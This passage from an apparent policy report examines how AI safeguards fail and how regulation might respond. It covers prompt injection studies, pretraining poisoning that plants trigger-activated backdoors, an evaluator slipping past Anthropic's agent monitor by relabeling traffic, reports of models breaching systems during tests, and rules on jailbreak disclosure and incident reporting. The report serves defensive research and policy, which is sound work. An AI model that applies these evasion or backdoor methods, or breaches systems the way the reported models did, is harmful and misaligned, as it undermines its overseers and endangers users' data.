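Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured what happens to such labels inside a model. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to read from the model's internal numbers whether the model was treating text as a user's message, its own reasoning or material from a tool such as a browser. They trained the probe on identical text under each label, so it could learn only the effect of the labels.

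They then placed text written in the style of a user's message under the label for tool material. In three models, the probe still rated the text 79% to 88% likely to be a user's message, so its style had outweighed its label.

This confusion also predicted successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded when the probe measured the least confusion and 70% when it measured the most. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues rewrote the planted text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style was a cause of the attacks' success and not just correlated with it.

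Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that no model which processes both kinds of text together can guarantee separation. Part of it uses a standard formula for the error rate of the best possible detector, when half the text is trusted and half is not:

error rate = ½ × (1 − *D*)

*D* measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At *D* = 0.98, even the best possible detector would be wrong 1% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly would look for those cases.

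The proof is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the two kinds of text still overlap once the model has taken their context into account. Their definition of security also requires only that a model react in the same way to different encodings of the same content. An assistant that forwarded invoices whenever someone requested them by email, however the request was written, would satisfy that definition and still be useless. The measurements by Ye and colleagues are better evidence for the explanation than the proof.

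Other designs may reduce the problem. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the numbers that represent each token according to whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. An attacker can't forge this marking by writing in a particular style. The paper reports much better separation of instructions from data and more resistance to prompt injection, without special security training. But the model still processes both kinds of text through the same layers, so nothing forces it to ignore a command in the data.

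The history of conventional software suggests that knowing why an attack works may not lead to a quick fix. In a buffer overflow, data written into a computer's memory runs as program code. Pant and colleagues note that researchers described this weakness in 1972, but engineers took about three decades to contain it with layered defences. These included checks added to programs in 1998 and, from 2003, processors that could refuse to run data as code.

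### Limits on what an agent may do

If developers can't reliably stop a model from following hidden instructions, they can still limit the damage when it does. David C recommends ordinary software controls around the model and quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

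This would limit the accountancy firm's email assistant, when it reads an email from a stranger, to what the firm would let a stranger do. It could send the firm's opening hours but not open client files. An email from a client could give it access to only that client's invoices. Hidden instructions might still lead the model to try to forward other invoices, but the software around it would block the attempt.

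The rule that David C quotes is stricter than the British code and EN 304 223. Under those two, a firm that bought an assistant to answer routine mail could give it permanent access to every client file. Under the rule he quotes, the assistant's access would depend on whose text it had just read.

The rule takes some care to apply. An assistant has to identify who wrote a message, but criminals can forge a sender's address or break into a client's mailbox. When a conversation includes several people, the assistant should have only the privileges they all share. A colleague's report may contain a paragraph copied from a website, and software that is set to trust the whole report because of its author would trust that paragraph too.

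Limiting permissions also makes an agent somewhat less useful. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks every action against rules. On a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an unprotected agent completed 84%.

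A loss of seven percentage points would be acceptable for many office tasks. But CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what it writes, so a malicious web page could still make the agent give its user a false summary. Somebody also has to write the rules that the software enforces.

Government advice has moved in this direction. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the NCSC urged human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) states that agents can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". Neither agency's advice is binding, but both could help a court or regulator decide what a careful company should have done.

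Filters still have some use because they stop casual attackers and record attempts. David C warns particularly against filters that block known phrases, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase an instruction. A rule that required only a filter would let a provider comply while its agent kept every dangerous permission. An inspector could also check a limit on permissions more easily than a filter's quality, because checking whether an agent can send mail without approval doesn't require a settled theory of prompt injection.

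### A few hundred poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Developers once had reason to hope that larger datasets would protect them, because an attacker who had to control a fixed share would need to poison more documents as datasets grew.

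Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on an amount of data suited to their size, and the others on half or twice that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

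Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive later safety training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean material to turn them into agents. They counted an attack as successful if any of 32 tries worked.

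| Model size | Attack success rate after clean training |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% |

These figures are for the more effective of two kinds of trigger. The other worked 10.5% of the time on the largest model. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who checked their abilities would not have noticed the poisoning. But when the team reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, using the less effective trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, a tenth as many, so a rule shouldn't treat 250 as a universal danger level.

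Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found a different effect of size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They biased models towards one of two rival companies, then trained them further on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a command tied to a trigger. Neither team tested models as large as commercial ones, so the effect of size at that scale is unknown.

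Graf and colleagues also estimated how much poison would reach a training set through public comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. A developer's software would extract 71.9% of the text planted there, and 5.5% of that would pass the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The filters remove most of the poison, but an attacker can compensate by using automated accounts to post more comments.

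A percentage limit on suspect data would therefore give poor protection. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens, and a poisoned document averaged 1,680. A limit of 0.001% would allow about 1,550 such documents, six times the number that worked. A duty to filter could also fail, since *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoning that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every sample.

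There is a stronger case for requiring records of where data came from, because a developer that learns of a poisoned source can find out which models used it. These records don't prevent the attack, and retraining a large model is very expensive. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to restrict and check what an agent does, for example by requiring approval for risky commands. Whatever the trigger was, a poisoned agent eventually has to take a harmful action, which these checks could catch.

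### How encryption standards are made

People who think AI rules have come too early often point to encryption. In 1997, the American standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to design a replacement for its Data Encryption Standard (DES). Fifteen designs entered the contest in 1998, all with full public descriptions, and researchers around the world, including rival teams, spent the next two years attacking them. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999, chose a Belgian design in 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

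A later contest shows why the waiting is worthwhile. In 2016, NIST asked for encryption methods that would withstand quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, was still under consideration in 2022, after nearly five years of public scrutiny, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first standards from the contest in 2024, without SIKE, so no government had required anyone to install it.

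The EU passed its AI law before standards bodies had worked out how to comply with it. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, as cryptographers attack candidates in the early rounds of a contest, and most of the defences failed.

Rules may not have to wait for a full theory of why attacks work. Nobody has proved that the AES encryption standard is secure. Cryptographers trust it mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Legislators could get similar evidence about AI safeguards by funding public attempts to break candidate defences before making any of them compulsory.

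Such a contest would be harder to run for AI than for ciphers. A cipher has a precise goal, which is to keep a message secret from anyone without the key, and its design stays fixed for decades. A company may replace its AI model every few months, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. A contest could start with the software that controls an agent's permissions, which is more like a cipher because it can be small, stable and open to inspection.

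Waiting also leaves users exposed. In 1998, while cryptographers were still comparing candidates, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. Banks and companies still had to protect their data, so many applied DES three times over until the new standard was ready. AI users similarly need temporary protection that doesn't depend on which defence eventually proves best.

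### Steam boilers and rules without a theory

Supporters of early rules can point to steam boilers. Explosions on American steamboats killed hundreds of people in the first half of the nineteenth century, and engineers disagreed about whether the cause was steadily rising pressure, low water or explosive gases. Scientists had no good theory of how cracks spread through a solid until the 1920s.

Congress did not wait for an explanation of why boilers exploded before regulating them. The Steamboat Act of 1852 limited boiler pressure, required engineers to be licensed and had inspectors test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Deaths from explosions fell in the years that followed, though a boiler explosion on the *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people in 1865. The test was useful whatever caused the explosions, because it left a margin between the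 pressure a boiler had withstood and the pressure it would operate at.

The boiler case supports limits on an AI agent's actions better than it supports tests of a model's safeguards. A boiler that survives a high pressure will probably survive a lower one next week, but a model that survives one set of jailbreaks may fail against the next, so a test of safeguards can't provide the same kind of safety margin. Limits on actions come closer to providing that margin. If an agent can pay at most €100 without approval, a single unapproved payment can't lose more than that, no matter why the model made it.

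Other measures also remain useful if the explanations turn out to be wrong, because they don't depend on knowing why attacks work. Jiang and colleagues recommend that before release, developers of high-risk systems work out who might attack those systems and how. After release, companies should log prompt injections, track how often attacks succeed and have procedures for incidents and patches. The logs would also help researchers explain why attacks work.

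Rules for agents are better supported than rules for chatbots. Research on prompt injection and research on poisoning both support restricting and checking what an agent can do. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon, the harm is in the answer itself, and there may be no later action for software to block. Rules against jailbreaks therefore have to rely more on explanations of how refusal and safety training work, which are less settled.

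## How regulators and developers learn about vulnerabilities

Companies' records contain much of the evidence that could establish how AI models' refusals fail. A developer can search its logs for attempted jailbreaks and see which ones worked. Officials and standards drafters can't search these logs, so they depend on outside testers, independent researchers and the incidents that companies report.

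### What outside testers can see

Until 2026, most outside testers worked through an interface much like a customer's, sending requests to a nearly finished model and reading the answers. This access is enough to find a jailbreak but often not to learn why it works. A tester who can't see the classifiers' scores doesn't know whether a failed attack came close to succeeding. Without access to a version of the model that has the safeguards removed, the tester also can't tell whether a vague answer about a pathogen means that the safeguards worked or that the model couldn't have given a more detailed one.

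AI developers have mostly set the terms for outside assessments of their models. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how members use outside assessors "where appropriate", with the developer choosing the timing and depth. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

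The GPAI Code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, goes further by requiring signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or they can't find anyone qualified. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. After release, signatories must give some evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the number of evaluators and their access need only be "adequate", which leaves companies a lot of room to limit both.

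Government testers in Britain and the United States also rely on voluntary agreements, which is why a Commons committee wants a statutory power of access. The European Commission already has one. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives and show either that the company's documents are insufficient to judge compliance or that it is investigating a systemic risk. The power is therefore better suited to following up a suspicion than to discovering an unknown weakness.

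### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues proposed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk assessors. The evaluators could test internal systems, question staff and read incident logs, and would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details from the reports but not unwelcome findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to its board and eventually to a government body.

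Regulators in other industries already keep staff on site. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners have a permanent presence at the largest banks.

In the first trial in AI, in March 2026, one employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The system covered only traffic with a certain label, so changing the label avoided it. METR wrote that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A second visit, to investigate the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, lasted six days. The evaluators could not query the model involved.

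The proposal focuses on companies' own use of AI agents, but the method would also work for testing safeguards against misuse. An embedded tester could run a jailbreak and follow the alert through the company to see whether anyone closed the account. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. That objection is weaker for jailbreaks because customers attack the finished model, but testing late still leaves less time for repairs.

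In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with staff the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

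Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception. The review doesn't examine how well the models resist jailbreaks, which limits what it can reveal about attacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the pilot, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

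More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Those conditions would make the evaluators' reports more trustworthy, but a company can still stop inviting evaluators, while a regulator's resident inspectors would not need an invitation.

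### Legal protection for researchers

Independent researchers find many attacks without anyone's invitation, and some risk losing their accounts or being sued for it. The GPAI Code addresses part of this problem. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

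1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
2. They don't intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across any, they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as they legally can.
3. They don't intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
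4. They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Disclosure under an agreed policy and timetable doesn't count as a threat.
5. They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Publishing a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons would increase that risk for as long as the jailbreak worked. A company that couldn't strengthen its safeguards enough to stop the jailbreak could therefore argue for keeping it secret indefinitely.

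The promise also seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted under its own selection criteria. A student who finds a jailbreak using an ordinary account would probably have to rely on general law or the company's goodwill.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. A later administration could withdraw this policy, and companies can still sue researchers. US copyright law also restricts breaking digital locks. In October 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, partly because it thought the researchers' main obstacle was companies' control of their own platforms.

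Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as Parliament passed it in 1990, has no defence for good-faith research. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one. Jailbreakers face less legal risk under the Act than someone who tests whether hidden text in an email can extract another firm's files.

Most people who test chatbots are more likely to have their accounts closed than to face legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow disclosure rules. They found that companies' protections were patchy and often covered conventional security flaws but not harmful outputs. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, published a standard promise for AI research that companies can adopt.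 Unlike a statute, such a promise protects researchers only from the companies that make it.

### A flaw without a patch

Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately to the developer, allow time for a fix, and then publish the details. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on the developer, and the patch protects users by the time attackers read the details.

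Reporting a flaw privately before publishing it can work for AI when the weakness is in the system around a model. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that a prompt injection in a single email could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and both companies disclosed it publicly in June. The flaw received a number in the CVE catalogue, the public list security teams use to track software flaws.

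A jailbreak often has no such fix, because the weakness is in the model. A researcher who publishes after 90 days gives attackers the details while the weakness still exists, but one who waits for a complete repair may never publish.

Evaluators' own rules haven't fully resolved this. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of "security vulnerabilities", which it defines as flaws with a specific and feasible technical fix. It counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, although many of them have no such fix. It treats most other weaknesses in safeguards as "behavioral flaws", which it handles differently. That is sensible for a chatbot that gives poor advice, because people can protect themselves better if they know about the problem.

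One attack can also work on several companies' models. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers report flaws to many makers at once, described two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from most of the leading developers. A CVE number normally identifies a flaw in a particular product, so it is poorly suited to a weakness shared by eight separately trained models.

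Companies don't always coordinate, even when they know they share a problem. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks. A jailbreak that worked on several companies' models would raise the same difficulty, although these breaches were not jailbreaks.

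Reporting to a single company can also fail. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher complains that Anthropic doesn't answer his emails and that ways around Claude's safeguards still work after he and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon's CERT team described them in July. This is only the researcher's account, and the article includes no claim that any of the methods is universal.

Chip makers faced a comparable problem in 2017, when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Spectre had no complete fix, but the manufacturers and operating system makers worked in secret on partial protections for about seven months before publication in January 2018. They knew which companies to tell and had a date to work towards. AI developers could do the same for a jailbreak that affects closed models, though not for open-weight copies.

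Some shared systems for AI flaws exist, though none covers the whole field:

- The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, mostly from the news.
- MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attack techniques in its ATLAS knowledge base and runs a scheme for sharing incidents confidentially.
- The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members.

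*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a central body that would receive reports of AI flaws in a standard format and pass each one to every developer whose model might be affected. This body would need strong security because it would hold a valuable collection of working attacks.

### When companies must report incidents

Regulators can learn from incident reports which attacks cause harm outside a laboratory. The main rules define "incident" differently.

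| Rule | What a company must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents, such as death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights law | The authority in the member state where it happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach of rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
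| GPAI Code | Serious incidents that the company's model led to, or probably did | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours |

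The Code's deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. That day may come long after the attack, as when Anthropic learned of the Bangui operation from outside investigators. The company must update its report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report is especially useful because it must analyse the cause, including the inputs used and how anyone got round the safeguards.

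Illinois has added independent audits as another source of information. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's safety framework rules, as Charnock and colleagues note. An auditor might find a weakness before it causes an incident, but only if the audit examines more than paperwork. OpenAI has proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

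Most attacks fall below all these thresholds. A prompt injection that made the accountancy firm's email assistant forward a client's invoices would cause no deaths or infrastructure failures. European data protection law might require the firm to report the leak of personal data to a data protection authority within 72 hours. The authority would then learn what had leaked, but might learn little about the attack.

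Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, receive even less attention. The Code requires signatories to take them into account when they reassess their models, but sets no deadline for reporting them separately. By contrast, American pilots have been able since 1976 to report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes names and shares the lessons across the industry. Reporting can also protect pilots from some penalties, which gives them a reason to admit mistakes.

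### The path of one jailbreak

The universal jailbreak that UK AISI found for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is not known to have harmed anyone, but developers and regulators elsewhere had good reason to want the details. The table shows what each of them would learn under existing arrangements.

| Who could use the information | Route | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | UK AISI normally reports attacks and works with the developer on fixes | The full method |
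| The public | Published evaluation results | That the jailbreak exists and what it achieved |
| Other developers | Voluntary sharing, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum | Whatever OpenAI or UK AISI chose to share |
| The EU's AI Office | An updated model report, if the jailbreak undermined OpenAI's safety justification | Probably a summary, after a "reasonable" time |
| California | None, because the jailbreak caused no critical safety incident | Nothing |
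| Firms that build products on the model | Warnings from the developer, which the British code recommends but can't enforce | Perhaps a general warning |
| People who write technical standards | No dedicated route | What they read or learn at work |

Detailed knowledge of an attack therefore stays mainly with the developer and the institute that found it. A private contract can restrict it further. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent's biology safeguards, participants had to agree to keep all their prompts and findings confidential. OpenAI could use a successful entry to improve its filters, but the winner couldn't warn other developers, such as Google.

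In the case of Claude Fable 5, the information reached the government quickly but by a different route, through a competitor's chief executive. *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy told officials that researchers had used the model to obtain information about cyberattacks, and *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the government's action to a phone call from him. Anthropic, which had to fix the problem, says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's order came without specific details of the security concern. A standard report would have let officials compare the technique with what other models could already do before they acted.

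### Publication and secrecy

Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers. In UK AISI's tests, reusing a known attack was far quicker than developing a new one, and Timm and colleagues broke Grok and Gemini using only published techniques. If nobody can patch the flaw, waiting a few weeks to publish delays this harm but doesn't prevent it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. If Nasr and colleagues had not published their results, buyers and standards drafters might still believe that the defences the researchers broke stopped nearly every attack. Disclosure also speeds up fixes. Ashish Arora and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), found that disclosing a flaw made a software maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time. AI developers may respond less when no patch exists, but they could still restrict a feature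 or warn customers.

To decide whether a filter is an adequate safeguard, rule-makers need to know what type of attack defeated it, how long that took, what access the attacker had, and whether the attack also worked on other models. They rarely need the text of the attack, so a researcher can publish these details and give the working prompts only to affected developers and government testers. Outsiders then cannot check the result themselves, so a second team should repeat the test before anyone bases a rule on it.

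Prompt injection vulnerabilities should be disclosed more openly than jailbreaks that elicit information about weapons. The victims of prompt injection are often companies that use the product, and they can protect themselves by removing one of its permissions if they know about the risk. Knowing the details of a jailbreak doesn't help the target of a biological attack. A disclosure rule could therefore set a short deadline when users can act on a warning and allow a longer delay when they can't, with someone other than the developer reviewing the delay.

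### From a finding to a rule

Once a finding reaches the right people, the time it takes to affect a rule depends on the kind of rule.

| Route | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art clause | The GPAI Code's requirement to test safeguards with the latest techniques | No new text, but the company must reassess its framework only once a year unless something prompts it sooner |
| Official guidance | The US standards agency NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, published in January 2024 and revised in March 2025 | 14 months |
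| Voluntary code | Regular reviews of the GPAI Code, as its chairs suggested | About two years |
| Technical standard | Normal review of a European standard | Up to five years |
| Statute | The EU's ban on nudifiers, from the member states' proposal to its application | About nine months, which is unusually fast |
| Statute | The AI Act's high-risk duties, from proposal to application | More than six years |

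A state-of-the-art clause is potentially the fastest route, but its speed depends on how "state of the art" is defined. Under the GPAI Code's definition, a technique could count soon after publication. The AI Act's "generally acknowledged" state of the art changes more slowly because other experts must first accept the technique. An attack known only to one company and its contractors can hardly become generally acknowledged, so confidentiality agreements especially slow down this kind of rule.

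Guidance takes longer but gives companies clearer instructions. It also lets officials correct a mistake without changing the underlying duty. Standards can carry more legal weight, but their drafters need agreement from many national bodies. A company may also design a product around one edition and resist the next.

Prompt injection shows how long the whole process can take. Europe's draft cybersecurity standard defines the attack, but the duties the standard supports will not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027, more than five years after Simon Willison named the attack.
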